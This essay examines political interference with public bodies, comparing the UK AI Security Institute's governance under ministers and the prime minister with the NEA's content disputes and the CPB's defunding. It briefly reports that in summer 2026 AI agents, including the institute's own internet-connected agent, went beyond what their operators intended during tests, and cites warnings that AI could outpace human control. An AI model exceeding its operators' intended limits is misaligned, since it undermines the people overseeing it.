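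The question came back after the summer of 2026, when AI agents belonging to several organisations got out of control during tests. In a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked Narayan whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary", but by early December the government had passed no law for the institute. The measures Burnham announced on November 30 included a cyber security bill for essential services but nothing to put the institute on a statutory footing.

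People in this debate tend to confuse giving the institute power over companies, for example to demand access to a model, with making it more independent of ministers. The manifesto promise and the parliamentary questions were about power over companies, while Kyle's arm's-length plan was about independence. A law that granted only power over companies could make interference more tempting, because a minister who controlled the testers could use them to threaten a company or do it a favour.

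### What the new name changed

Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, and explained it ten days later in a letter to Onwurah. Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, because his department was dealing with those elsewhere. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

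The letter left the institute's most speculative subject in place. Kyle cited the international scientific report on AI safety, which warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute also continued some research on AI's social effects. It has since published large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, which it features on its home page.

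Critics thought more had changed than the list of topics. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and saw it as a turn towards using advanced AI in defence. Kyle's letter supports a narrower reading, since it describes the joint work as assessing what AI models can do in science with both civil and military uses. But a body that works mainly with security agencies will produce more findings that someone can justify keeping secret.

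Kyle also wrote that he had "instructed the Institute." Giving a public, general instruction was a proper use of his power, but he could have used the same power to give a worse one in private. His assurance about bias research depended on a department that closed 17 months later.

### Into the prime minister's office

Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT within a week. The government's digital service went to the culture department, AI adoption to the business department, and UK AISI to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (Ball, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026). The same office houses an AI Taskforce that supports the prime minister. Ollie Ilott, a former director of the institute, heads the taskforce (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

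Both countries' testers therefore moved closer to the head of government in the same year. The British government announced its reorganisation and explained it to Parliament in a written statement, while the American arrangement came out through leaks. Nothing suggests that Burnham was punishing the institute. He was breaking up a whole department, and he moved the institute to a more powerful part of government than most of the department's other bodies went to.

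Working for the prime minister benefits the institute. It can report a finding about a dangerous model to the prime minister without going through a department that has other priorities. It may also find it easier to get other departments to act. Ball recalls that the government's digital service had its early successes with the backing of the Cabinet Office, which let it make reluctant departments comply. And if access to models now depends partly on Washington, it helps that the prime minister can call the president.

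The risks come from a prime minister's other goals. Burnham's new Cabinet committee on AI is supposed to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Narayan holds posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so the minister who speaks for the institute's work also belongs to the department that promotes AI adoption. DSIT had the same conflict, since Kyle was responsible for both the institute and the government's plan for AI growth. But a prime minister could have overruled a technology secretary who pressured the testers, while nobody in the government can overrule a prime minister who does the same.

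The move also ties the institute to an office that changes with its occupant. DSIT lasted three years. One consultant who works with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October, while officials worked out who they now worked for. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished department.

### Who could refuse an instruction

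The government chooses the institute's leaders. Ministers picked Hogarth as the first chair. In September 2026 Burnham, Narayan and the Cabinet Office jointly announced the new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, run a unit inside the government. No law specific to the institute sets out how to choose these people, how long they serve or when ministers may dismiss them.

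The institute has a chair and vice-chair, but as a directorate it has no board with the legal authority to refuse a minister's instruction. Its officials are bound by the Civil Service Code, which forbids them to knowingly mislead Parliament or the public. An official could cite the code to refuse to falsify a result, but it would be much less help if a minister wanted to delay or withhold a true report.

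The institute and the prime minister's office have overlapped closely. Until the end of September, Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. When she stepped back for personal reasons, Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres. She was therefore helping to run the tests while also helping to attract the industry. Nothing suggests that this affected a result, and her access to two prime ministers probably helped the institute a lot. But if the institute had its own board, the board would probably have asked her to choose between the two jobs.

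### The letter of November 29

On Sunday, November 29, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about the speed of AI progress. They wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Their main conclusion, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), was that on the current course AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

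Part of their evidence came from the institute's own tests. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Other evidence came from the companies. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

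Burnham decided when the public would see the letter. On the Monday, his office announced in a press release that he had asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. Ten minutes later, the government published its page for the letter (AI Security Institute, 2026) under the names of Burnham and his office. The institute also posted the letter on its own site as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

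That day he was appearing before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read out the directors' main conclusion, including the words about uncertainty, and called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads it in 2027. He also gave the institute two more tasks, which are to publish details of proposed international standards and to offer its expertise to other countries.

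Burnham used stronger language than the institute. He spoke of a "dangerous tipping point". The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, explains that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Readers could notice the difference because both texts were public, which is a good argument for publishing advice of this kind.

The letter is still weak evidence of the institute's independence. Burnham liked the message and built a diplomatic campaign on it, so an institute he controlled would have published it too. The evidence suggests only that the directors didn't invent their case to suit him. In May, when Keir Starmer was still prime minister, the institute had published the finding that task lengths were doubling every five months, and Narayan repeated it to Parliament in September. The directors also included their doubts, which a speechwriter might have cut.

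### A harder test

The institute faced a more demanding situation in summer 2026, when it was among the organisations whose AI agents went beyond what their operators intended during tests. It had deliberately given its agent internet access. Narayan told Parliament in September that the institute had stopped all the relevant work, investigated and published the results (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The institute, which tests other people's safeguards, admitted that its own were too weak. But the incidents that summer affected outside organisations, so hiding this one would have been risky, and the admission did not contradict anything ministers wanted to say.

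A proper test of the institute's independence would need a finding that could hurt the prime minister politically. The government is putting £500 million directly into British AI companies through its sovereign AI fund, and the institute might find a serious flaw in one of those companies' models in the week before ministers were due to launch it in hospitals. Or it might have damaging results on an American model while Britain was negotiating with the White House for access to the next one.

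A reassuring finding could also be politically awkward. Burnham has said publicly that a tipping point is near, and he wants leaders to sign an agreement at a summit in November 2027. If the institute's tests that autumn showed that progress had slowed sharply, he would have a reason to want the report delayed until after the summit.

In each case, the evidence of independence would be that the report appeared on a date fixed beforehand, in the words the directors had approved, and that the same directors were still in their jobs a year later. Outsiders would also need to know that the test had taken place. The order to stop publishing at the US centre became known only through a leak. A British prime minister could hold back a single report much less conspicuously, and UK AISI has no legal duty to list the tests it is running.

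## The National Endowment for the Arts and pressure over content

The National Endowment for the Arts, the US federal agency for arts grants, has legal protections that neither AI institute has. A law sets out its duties, outside experts judge the applications, and a council whose members serve staggered terms reviews the experts' choices. Politicians have still put heavy pressure on it twice, in the years after 1989 and again since January 2025, both times over the content of the art.

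### The design of 1965

The sponsors of the National Foundation on the Arts and the Humanities Act of 1965 knew that public money could bring political control. Congressman John Monagan wanted the government to give artists "support but not control". Judge William Smith (2025) describes the system as later Congresses have amended it in *Memorandum and Order*, a ruling in a lawsuit against the Endowment.

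An application first goes to a panel, mostly of people from the arts, which must judge it "solely on the basis of artistic excellence and artistic merit". The panel's choices go to the National Council on the Arts. Its eighteen voting members are private citizens whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. They serve staggered six-year terms and must wait two years before they can serve again. The chair of the Endowment, also a presidential appointee, makes the final decision. A separate clause forbids the federal government from controlling the policies, staff or operations of the groups it funds.

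The system is better at preventing favouritism by the chair than at preventing a veto. The chair cannot fund a project that the Council has rejected, but can refuse one that both the panel and the Council support. The chair also appoints the panels.

### Two photographers and four performers

In 1989 the work of two photographers set off the first dispute. Andres Serrano had photographed a crucifix in urine, and a retrospective of Robert Mapplethorpe's work included homoerotic pictures that several members of Congress condemned as pornographic. The Endowment had supported both projects only indirectly, through organisations it funded.

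Congress cut a token amount from the Endowment's next budget to show its disapproval, though the total still rose. Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, wanted limits on the art itself, and Congress passed a softened version of his amendment that barred money for work the Endowment considered obscene. To enforce it, the Endowment made grant recipients sign an "obscenity pledge". *Artistic Freedom v. Censorship*, a law review article from the time, covers both the legal challenges to the pledge and its repeal.

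In 1990 Congress amended the Endowment's founding law and heeded an independent commission's warning against standards aimed at particular viewpoints. It prohibited grants for obscene projects and added what became known as the decency clause. Under the clause, artistic excellence and merit remain the criteria, but the chair must also consider "general standards of decency" and respect for Americans' diverse beliefs and values.

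In June 1990, before the clause existed, the Endowment's chair, John Frohnmayer, vetoed grants that a peer panel had approved for the performance artists Karen Finley, John Fleck, Holly Hughes and Tim Miller. *National Endowment for the Arts*, an encyclopedia article, attributes the vetoes to the subject matter of the work. Congress had barred funding only for obscene art, so Frohnmayer went further than the law required, apparently hoping to calm the agency's critics.

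President George H. W. Bush later forced Frohnmayer out despite the vetoes, while Patrick Buchanan was attacking the Endowment in his campaign against Bush for the Republican nomination. The law gave the chair a four-year term but no protection from removal, so the president did not have to show that Frohnmayer had done anything wrong.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The four artists sued. The government settled their individual claims for $252,000 in damages and legal fees, so the courts never gave a final judgment on the vetoes. The artists' challenge to the decency clause continued, and in November 1996 an appeals court struck the clause down by two votes to one, according to an account at CSULB, a California state university. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in June 1998, in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley*.

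Justice Sandra Day O'Connor upheld the clause by reading it as encouragement rather than a requirement. The Art Newspaper (1998) reported that the Court considered it "merely hortatory". Because the clause did not rule out any particular viewpoint, O'Connor concluded that it did not, on its face, violate the right to free speech. But she warned that the Court "would confront a different case" if the Endowment used its subjective criteria to penalise disfavoured viewpoints.

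Justices Antonin Scalia and David Souter both thought she had avoided the issue, because they believed that the clause did disfavour some viewpoints. Scalia agreed with the result, since he thought Congress could do this with its own money, but he accused her of upholding the law "by gutting it", as the legal journalist Stuart Taylor recounts. Souter, who dissented alone, would have struck the clause down for disfavouring those viewpoints.

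The Dramatists Guild's *From the Archives* says that all sides considered the decision at least a partial victory, and the Endowment's chair at the time, William Ivey, said the agency was pleased. But the decision left the Endowment with a clause that a nervous chair could cite. A rejected artist could hardly contest it, because they would have to show that they lost the grant because of a viewpoint, and an agency that turns down most applicants on merit seldom leaves proof of this.

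The decision also did not limit Congress's control over the Endowment's budget. Bloom (1999), a law review article, suggested that Congress and the Court might have hoped to insulate the Endowment from "further and possibly fatal attack", but said it was too early to know whether they had succeeded. Congress had already made its largest cut to the Endowment's funding two years before the ruling.

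### The cut of 1996

The Endowment's budget rose for three years after the photographs caused a scandal, then fell slightly. The large cut came only after Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994. The appropriation for 1996 was $99.5 million, 39% less than the year before. The Republican Study Committee's *History of NEA Funding* (2005), a brief by House conservatives, marks the change of majority beside the figures.

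The figures below are not adjusted for inflation. Those up to 2008 come from the National Endowment for the Arts, and those for 2010 and 2013 come from the fact sheet *NEA Funding History*. The 2021 figure comes from Americans for the Arts' *NEA Appropriations History 1966-2021*, and those since 2023 come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Foundation on the Arts and Humanities* (2026).

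| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | $169.1 million | The dispute over Serrano and Mapplethorpe begins |
| 1990 | $171.3 million | Frohnmayer refuses the four artists |
| 1992 | $176.0 million | Highest figure before the cut |
| 1995 | $162.3 million | Last budget from a Democratic Congress |
| 1996 | $99.5 million | First budget from the new Republican Congress |
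| 2000 | $97.6 million | Lowest figure after the cut |
| 2008 | $144.7 million | |
| 2010 | $167.5 million | |
| 2013 | $146.0 million | |
| 2021 | $167.5 million | Still below the 1992 figure |
| 2023 to 2026 | $207.0 million each year | |

The recovery was slower than it looks in the table, which doesn't adjust for inflation. USAFacts, which compiles government statistics, calculates that the Endowment's inflation-adjusted spending fell from $592.3 million in 1980 to $220 million in 2024.

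It is hard to say how much of the 1996 cut was punishment. Many members of that Congress wanted a smaller government in general, and Congress also made deep cuts to the National Endowment for the Humanities, which had not funded the photographs. But the photographs had made the arts endowment easy to attack, and its opponents were still using them against it six years later. The episode at least partly fits the definition of defunding.

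Congress also ended most grants to individual artists. The Congressional Research Service lists the remaining exceptions as fellowships for creative writing and translation, for jazz and for traditional arts. An artist like Finley can no longer apply for the kind of grant that Frohnmayer refused her. This was an odd response to the events of 1989, because the money for the Serrano and Mapplethorpe projects had gone through organisations, which can still apply.

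### The "gender ideology" rule

The second period of pressure began with an order that President Trump signed on January 20, 2025. It forbade the use of federal funds to "promote gender ideology", which it described as replacing the biological category of sex with self-assessed gender identity. On February 6 the Endowment began requiring applicants to confirm that they understood this prohibition and would comply with the president's orders. The requirement closely resembled the obscenity pledge of 35 years earlier.

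Four arts groups, including Rhode Island Latino Arts, sued on March 6. The Endowment soon withdrew the requirement, and on April 30 it announced a different policy. The panels and the Council would judge applications as before, without regard to gender ideology. Only the chair would consider gender ideology, at the final stage, which had always been the weakest part of the 1965 design.

The new policy did not specify whether promoting gender ideology would count for or against a project. According to the court docket reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rhode Island Latino Arts v. National Endowment for the Arts*, Judge Smith noticed "some (potentially intentional) ambiguity" in the policy and ordered the government to answer three of the plaintiffs' requests for admission. The government then conceded that promoting gender ideology could count against a project but never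 in its favour.

That concession decided much of the case. In September 2025 Smith ruled that the art was the artists' speech, not the government's, partly because the Endowment neither thinks up nor edits the projects. The policy therefore penalised private people for a viewpoint, which was the "different case" O'Connor described in 1998.

Smith also found that the 1965 act gave the chair no power to adopt such a policy. He pointed out that the act leaves most of the judging to the panels and the Council, and he took the Council's long, staggered terms as a sign that Congress wanted to keep politics out. The Endowment had given no reason for the policy beyond the president's order. Smith struck down the policy and barred the Endowment from applying any similar standard to the plaintiffs or the theatres that one of them represents.

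The government appealed, and three judges in Boston heard the case on October 7, 2026. Schrader (2026), in *Judges press NEA on 'gender ideology' grant penalty*, reports that one of them asked about a president who named "10 groups who consistently vote against me" and told the Endowment to mark down their members. Jennifer Utrecht, the government's lawyer, said the government would not defend that. But she disagreed with a judge's suggestion that Congress had designed the Endowment's founding law to insulate grant decisions from political pressure.

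The working test for political interference does not catch the problem with this rule. The rule passes because it was general and public, and the president ordered it before anyone had judged that year's applications. It still determined part of the result, because the factor could only count in one direction. A published rule for testing AI models could have the same fault, for instance if it required testers to report political bias in foreign models and ignore it in domestic ones.

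In spring 2025 the Endowment also cancelled many grants it had already awarded, telling recipients that their projects no longer matched the administration's priorities. These cancellations applied to specific projects that the Endowment had already approved, so they look more like interference than the published rule does. Smith's ruling did not cover them.

Congress, meanwhile, has kept the Endowment's budget steady. The House defeated an attempt to eliminate its funding in 2023 and an attempt to cut it to the 2019 level in 2024, according to an advocacy page, *Support the Valuable Work Made Possible by the NEA!* On January 23 Trump signed the law that gave the Endowment another $207 million for 2026, according to the House Committee on Appropriations' *Advancing American Strength* (2026). For 2027 he has proposed $29 million, a cut of 86%. The Endowment therefore came under severe pressure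 over content in both 1990 and 2025, when its budget was stable or rising. A steady budget protects an agency from closure, but officials can still decide who gets the money.

### Caution without orders

Frohnmayer's vetoes are the clearest case of the Endowment refusing to fund risky work before anyone ordered it to. He issued them almost six years before the Endowment's budget collapsed, when Congress had cut only a token amount, so the threat of larger cuts seems to have been enough to prompt them.

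It is much harder to establish whether the agency stayed timid after 1996. A rejection for weak artistic merit looks the same as a rejection out of fear, and nobody keeps a record of the applications that artists decided not to write. A less adventurous list of grants after 1996 could also reflect the new law, which ended most grants to individual artists.

Some evidence in the Rhode Island case points away from lasting timidity. National Queer Theater, one of the plaintiffs, had won grants in earlier years before choosing the plays for its festival. The plaintiffs also listed funded projects that clashed with the views of the administration at the time. When the Endowment's staff gave the groups feedback, they advised them on how to present an application, not on changing the project. Such advice can still teach applicants what to leave out, but the plaintiffs did not complain about it.

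The evidence about applicants is better, and most of it is recent. *Brief of Amici Curiae National Coalition Against Censorship, Authors Guild, Dramatists Guild* (Sellars, Albert and colleagues, 2026) gathers accounts for the appeal court from groups that oppose the gender rule. The theatre director Annie Dorsen spoke to dozens of arts leaders between February and July 2025. Almost all had decided not to apply or to apply only with projects that avoided disfavoured subjects and artists.

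Two publishers gave up NEA funding. Electric Literature, which had received grants for nearly a decade, stopped applying. Poets & Writers lost one grant in the spring, then unexpectedly won another of $70,000 in July. Its board voted unanimously to turn the money down because it feared that accepting would prevent the organisation from serving transgender writers.

The brief is advocacy, and Dorsen was organising artists against the new rules when she had these conversations, so the leaders she spoke to may have been more worried than most. The cancellations happened in the same months, so fear of the rule cannot be separated from fear of losing a grant halfway through a project. A refusal of $70,000 is more convincing than a complaint because it cost the organisation money. But Poets & Writers and Electric Literature kept to their missions at a financial cost rather than censor themselves.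 The groups that censored themselves were those that kept applying and changed what they proposed. The plaintiffs told Smith that they had steered "far clear" of anything the chair might object to.

A small penalty can have this effect when few applications succeed, and the brief cites an estimate that fewer than one in ten do. Suppose a theatre has two equally good plays, each with a 10% chance of winning a $50,000 grant, and the rule lowers one play's chance to 8%. The average value of applying with that play falls from $5,000 to $4,000. The theatre loses nothing by submitting the other play, so it will probably switch without the chair having to reject anything.

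### Should taxpayers pay for art that offends them?

The critics' best argument is that refusing a grant silences nobody. Scalia wrote in 1998 that artists could go on shocking the middle classes, only without "the additional satisfaction of having the bourgeoisie taxed to pay for it". A Christian who regards Serrano's photograph as blasphemy has a real grievance if the government uses her taxes to support it, because she can't opt out as she could with a private gallery.

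Andrew Kleinfeld, the appeal judge who had voted to uphold the decency clause in 1996, distinguished between an entitlement, such as a pension, and a prize, as Mccoy explains in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley*. Kleinfeld reasoned that whoever awards a prize must prefer some content to other content. In a passage of his dissent that National Review quoted, he also complained that the government punishes private employers who are slow to dismiss disrespectful staff, yet could not even consider respect when awarding its own grants. Utrecht argued similarly in October 2026, describing the Endowment as a patron that turns down the vast majority of applicants.

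The usual reply is that taxpayers who admire the work also help pay for it, and that nearly every grant offends somebody. If offence were a reason to refuse a grant, the party in power would decide whose offence counted, and that could change with each election. Smith added that the government can endorse a project as good art without endorsing its message.

This reply does not remove the Christian taxpayer's grievance, but it suggests a remedy. Congress could close the Endowment, or limit it to restoring old theatres and teaching children the violin, and voters could judge that choice. But if the Endowment runs a competition on artistic merit and then marks down one side's ideas at the last stage, the winners and the public will wrongly believe that merit decided the result.

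### Lessons for a testing body

Scalia's argument has little force against an AI safety institute. People do not pay for a model test in order to enjoy or agree with the result, and an unwelcome finding is often the one they most need. Kleinfeld's point about prizes does not apply, because an institute that reports a dangerous flaw is not rewarding anyone.

Unlike a judgement of artistic merit, a test result can be checked by other people. If officials had lowered the US centre's published hacking score for GLM-5.2, any laboratory with the same test tasks could have downloaded the model and exposed the change. No experiment could have shown that Frohnmayer was wrong about Finley. This advantage is much smaller for a closed model, which only the developer and perhaps one other institute can examine. Testing also involves judgement, including which tasks to set and what score counts as dangerous.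 Officials who could not safely alter a score would have more reason to try to influence those choices.

Free speech law gave the artists their main victory, but it would probably not help the testers. Smith could protect the art because private people had made it, and he noted that the right to free speech does not restrict the government's control of its own speech. A report by civil servants at the US centre is the government's own speech. His other main ground, that the chair's policy exceeded her powers under the 1965 act, applies better to the testers. A judge could likewise decide whether officials had exceeded their powers over an AI institute if a law defined who may alter or withhold its findings.

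Any such law would have to reverse the Endowment's rule that the chair cannot approve a grant the Council has rejected. Congress made that rule because it worried about officials using grants to reward favourites. With a testing body, the greater danger is that someone suppresses a true report, so the law would have to stop the head of the institute, or a minister, from withholding a report that independent reviewers had cleared.

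Rules about finished reports can't help with tests that never start. An institute's staff choose what to test from a long list of possible dangers, and they could avoid an awkward one as easily as the theatre in the example switches plays. American health officials similarly backed away from gun research after Congress restricted it. Outsiders would be more likely to notice if the institute published its planned tests at the start of each year and had to explain any it dropped.

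## The Corporation for Public Broadcasting and money promised in advance

From 1975, Congress set the budget of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), which funded local stations, two years ahead. The National Endowment for the Arts, by contrast, has to ask Congress for its money every year. Congress funded the CPB in advance to prevent politicians who disliked a programme from retaliating in the next budget. The arrangement lasted until July 2025, when Congress took back two years of funding.

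### A private corporation without its own tax

In January 1967 the Carnegie Commission, which a private foundation had set up to study educational television, recommended that Congress create a nonprofit corporation to support programmes. It also proposed a tax on television sales to pay for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2025), the commission wanted a predictable income that did not depend on the annual budget process.

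Congress created the corporation that November but left out the tax. The *Public Broadcasting Act of 1967* kept the corporation outside the government and made its purpose to give broadcasters "maximum protection" from outside interference and control. It could not own or run a station. A president who wanted to change a broadcast therefore had to get past the corporation and then the independent local stations.

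The Senate had to confirm the fifteen directors, who served staggered six-year terms, and no more than eight could belong to one party. The president's party could still hold a majority of one. Congress later reduced the board to nine, with at most five from one party, which left the same margin.

It is less clear why Congress dropped the tax. In 1972 three Republican senators said that Congress had put off long-term funding because it did not yet know what the corporation would need. That is plausible, since the corporation was new and its first appropriation was only $5 million. But President Richard Nixon's staff had written the senators' statement during a fight over the corporation's money.

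### Nixon's veto

In September 1971 Nixon's daily news summary mentioned that Robert MacNeil and Sander Vanocur would present a weekly political programme on public television. An aide wrote in a memo that the president considered this "the last straw" and wanted all money for public broadcasting cut immediately. The memo appears in *Nixon Administration Public Broadcasting Papers, Summary of 1971*, a digest of the administration's files by the trade newspaper Current.

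Clay Whitehead, who ran the White House's telecommunications office, answered that nobody could do it that year. The government had already paid the corporation $30 million of its $35 million, and the law put that money beyond the president's control. The staff also thought a general cut would be unpopular because it would affect *Sesame Street* and local stations in 223 congressional districts as well as the news.

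They turned to the board instead. One aide wrote in October that Nixon wanted "left-wing commentators" off public television "at once", and that this would take eight loyal directors. Nixon had already appointed eight of the fifteen, but his staff thought they could rely on only four or five of them.

Threats to the budget worked faster. In early January 1972, Representative William Springer warned one of the directors that Congress would vote the corporation no money if it kept paying for news and political commentary. Current's *Nixon Administration Public Broadcasting Papers, Summary of 1972* includes the memo about his warning. Later that month the board voted to stop funding such programmes for national broadcast, but it rejected a broader ban on controversial subjects. The board may also have been responding to White House officials, who had been lobbying its members.

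In June 1972 Congress passed a bill authorising $65 million for the corporation for the next year and $90 million for the year after, by 254 votes to 69 in the House and 82 to 1 in the Senate. Nixon vetoed it on June 30. In his *Message from the President of the United States Vetoing H.R. 13918* (1972), he complained that the corporation was becoming the "center of power" in a system meant to serve local stations. He asked for $45 million for a single year, "subject to regular budgetary oversight and review".

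The complaint about centralisation was respectable. But in his memo recommending the veto, Whitehead also listed the aim of reducing federal support for "politically controversial programming", and he advised Nixon to withdraw his commitment to secure long-term funding. A corporation that had to request funding every year would be easier to influence.

The corporation's chairman and president both left their posts after the veto. The new chairman was Thomas Curtis, a former congressman whom Nixon had put on the board. Curtis resigned in 1973, alleging White House interference in the corporation's negotiations with the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS), which distributes national programmes to television stations. Current's *Nixon Administration Public Broadcasting Papers, Summary of 1973* (1979) notes that the board approved the agreement with PBS six weeks later. Nixon could not rely on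 the board's support even though he had by then appointed most of its directors.

### How forward funding worked

Forward funding means approving money one or more years before the year in which it is spent. President Gerald Ford's administration proposed approving money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) five years at a time. According to CPB, the committees that control spending accepted the reason for early funding but objected to authorising the programme and providing its money in a single law, because Congress normally does these in separate laws. The compromise was to provide the money two years ahead.

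The *Public Broadcasting Financing Act of 1975* authorised funding for five years. The corporation could receive 40% of the non-federal money that public broadcasting had raised two years earlier, up to a ceiling that rose from $88 million to $160 million. A House committee expected advance funding to go a long way towards removing "both the risk of and the appearance of undue interference".

On June 9, 2016, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 29 to 1 for a bill that included $445 million for the corporation in fiscal year 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Corporation for Public Broadcasting* (2016). Fiscal year 2019 would begin in October 2018. Suppose a documentary broadcast that week had infuriated the committee. Congress had already voted the corporation's money for 2017 and 2018, so the first ordinary budget the committee could cut in retaliation would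 not start for almost 28 months. There would be an election before then, and most of the anger would probably have passed.

The president could not avoid the delay by withholding the money. In the 1981 opinion *Appropriated Funds*, Congress's audit office, GAO, concluded that the law required the government to pay the corporation without reviewing or controlling how it used the funds. But GAO also found nothing to prevent Congress from cutting money it had already appropriated.

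### How Congress takes money back

A rescission is a law that cancels money Congress has already approved. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president proposes one by sending Congress a list of the sums to cancel. Congress then has 45 days to pass a bill cancelling all or part of them. If it does not, the government must make the money available.

The act also limits Senate debate on a rescission bill to ten hours, so a simple majority can pass it. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, which lets a minority block them. The corporation's opponents therefore needed only a simple majority in the Senate to cancel money that its supporters had usually needed 60 votes to secure.

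Congress first took back some of the corporation's advance money in 1981, six years after the compromise. The table draws on GAO (1981), GAO's *Status of Budget Authority That Was Proposed for Rescission*, Current's *Appropriations by Congress to CPB / Curve, 1969-2001* and the Congressional Research Service.

| When | Proposal | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | President Ronald Reagan asks to cancel $52 million of the 1983 money | Cancels $35 million, about a fifth of that year's total |
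| 1985 | Reagan asks to cancel some of the 1987 money | Lets the 45 days run out |
| 1995 | Opponents in Congress try to end the funding | Cancels $7 million for 1995, $37 million for 1996 and $55 million for 1997 |
| Budgets for 2006 to 2010 | President George W. Bush asks for a cancellation every year, rising from $10 million to $220 million | Keeps the funding broadly as promised |
| 2025 | President Donald Trump asks to cancel all of the 2026 and 2027 money | Cancels all of it |

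### The campaign of 2025

The Trump administration first tried to act without Congress. In April 2025 the White House moved to dismiss three of the corporation's directors. Four of the nine seats were already empty, so the dismissals would have left a board of two. The corporation sued, arguing that a president cannot remove the directors of a private body and that the real purpose was to prevent the board from holding a valid vote. The government replied that the president could remove his appointees at will. In June a judge refused to issue an emergency order protecting the three but let the case continue. They stayed in their posts, and in July the government sued to remove them.

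On May 1 Trump ordered the corporation and all federal agencies to stop funding PBS and National Public Radio (NPR), which produces and distributes radio news. The order also covered money that reached them through local stations' membership fees. Patricia Harrison, the corporation's president, replied that it was not a federal agency and that the law barred officials from exercising any "direction, supervision, or control" over it. NPR and PBS each sued before the end of May.

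The protections of 1967 and 1975 had more or less held up to this point. The corporation still operated under its own board, and Congress had approved its funding for the next two years, including the second year's funding only that March. On May 28, Trump asked Congress to cancel that funding.

The House passed the rescission by 214 votes to 212 on June 12, and the Senate passed an amended version by 51 to 48 on July 17. The House then accepted the Senate's changes, and the bill became law on July 24. Trump's request also covered more than $8 billion for other purposes, so a member who wanted to protect the corporation's funding had to vote against the whole package or get that funding taken out of it.

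The corporation had been due to receive $535 million in each of the two years, so the law cost it $1.07 billion. Under annual funding, Congress would have had only one year's money to cancel. The advance promise also didn't give the corporation much time to adjust, because the first cancelled year was due to begin on October 1, less than ten weeks after the bill became law. The White House's own budget had proposed leaving $30 million to cover closing costs, but the law cancelled that too.

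### The complaint about bias

The administration's main complaint was that NPR and PBS used public money to promote one side. In an April 2025 statement, the White House accused them of spreading "radical, woke propaganda disguised as 'news'". The previous month, a House subcommittee had questioned the heads of both organisations at a hearing titled "Anti-American Airwaves".

Critics could point to the corporation's founding law, which requires "strict adherence to objectivity and balance" in programmes on controversial subjects. Conservatives who believed the news was slanted were therefore asking for the balance Congress had promised in 1967. Other opponents thought that the internet had made public broadcasting unnecessary, or that a government with a large deficit could not afford it.

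Katherine Maher, NPR's chief executive, defended the network's impartiality at the hearing and described recent reforms. Paula Kerger of PBS said it constantly worked to present a range of viewpoints. Advocates added that local stations decide what to broadcast, but this doesn't really answer the complaint, because a programme can be slanted even if stations are free to drop it.

Their better argument is that the rescission was a poor way to make the news more balanced, because it also took money from rural stations' transmitters and children's television, as Nixon's staff had foreseen in 1971. Press reports put NPR's direct federal funding at about 1% of its income and PBS's at about 16%. The corporation had to spend 89% of its appropriation on grants to stations and programme producers. Some of that money reached NPR and PBS as fees, though nobody has a reliable total.

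Congress had the right to stop funding public broadcasting, and it did so by a public vote. To the extent that members voted for the rescission because of what NPR and PBS had broadcast, they were also cutting funding as punishment.

### After the closure

On August 1, 2025, eight days after the rescission became law, the corporation announced it would close. Senators had also left it out of their 2026 spending bill. In January 2026, its board voted to dissolve it, according to TheWrap's *Federal Judge Blocks Trump Executive Order Defunding NPR, PBS*.

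Most stations had other income. In 2024 the corporation's grants provided on average 10.6% of a public television station's revenue and 6% of a radio station's, though rural stations often depended on them far more. PBS cut its budget by 21%, and Maher said that the operations of 78 NPR member stations were at immediate risk. Many stations reported record donations. A year after the rescission, Folkenflik (2026), in *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts*, found both reinvention and "clear anxiety" in the system. South Dakota Public Broadcasting, for example, had laid off the presenter Lori Walsh and cancelled her show, then used listeners' donations to bring her back as a podcaster.

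An AI safety institute would be much worse off after a similar vote. It has no audience to ask for donations, and if it took money from the companies it tests, people would have reason to doubt its results.

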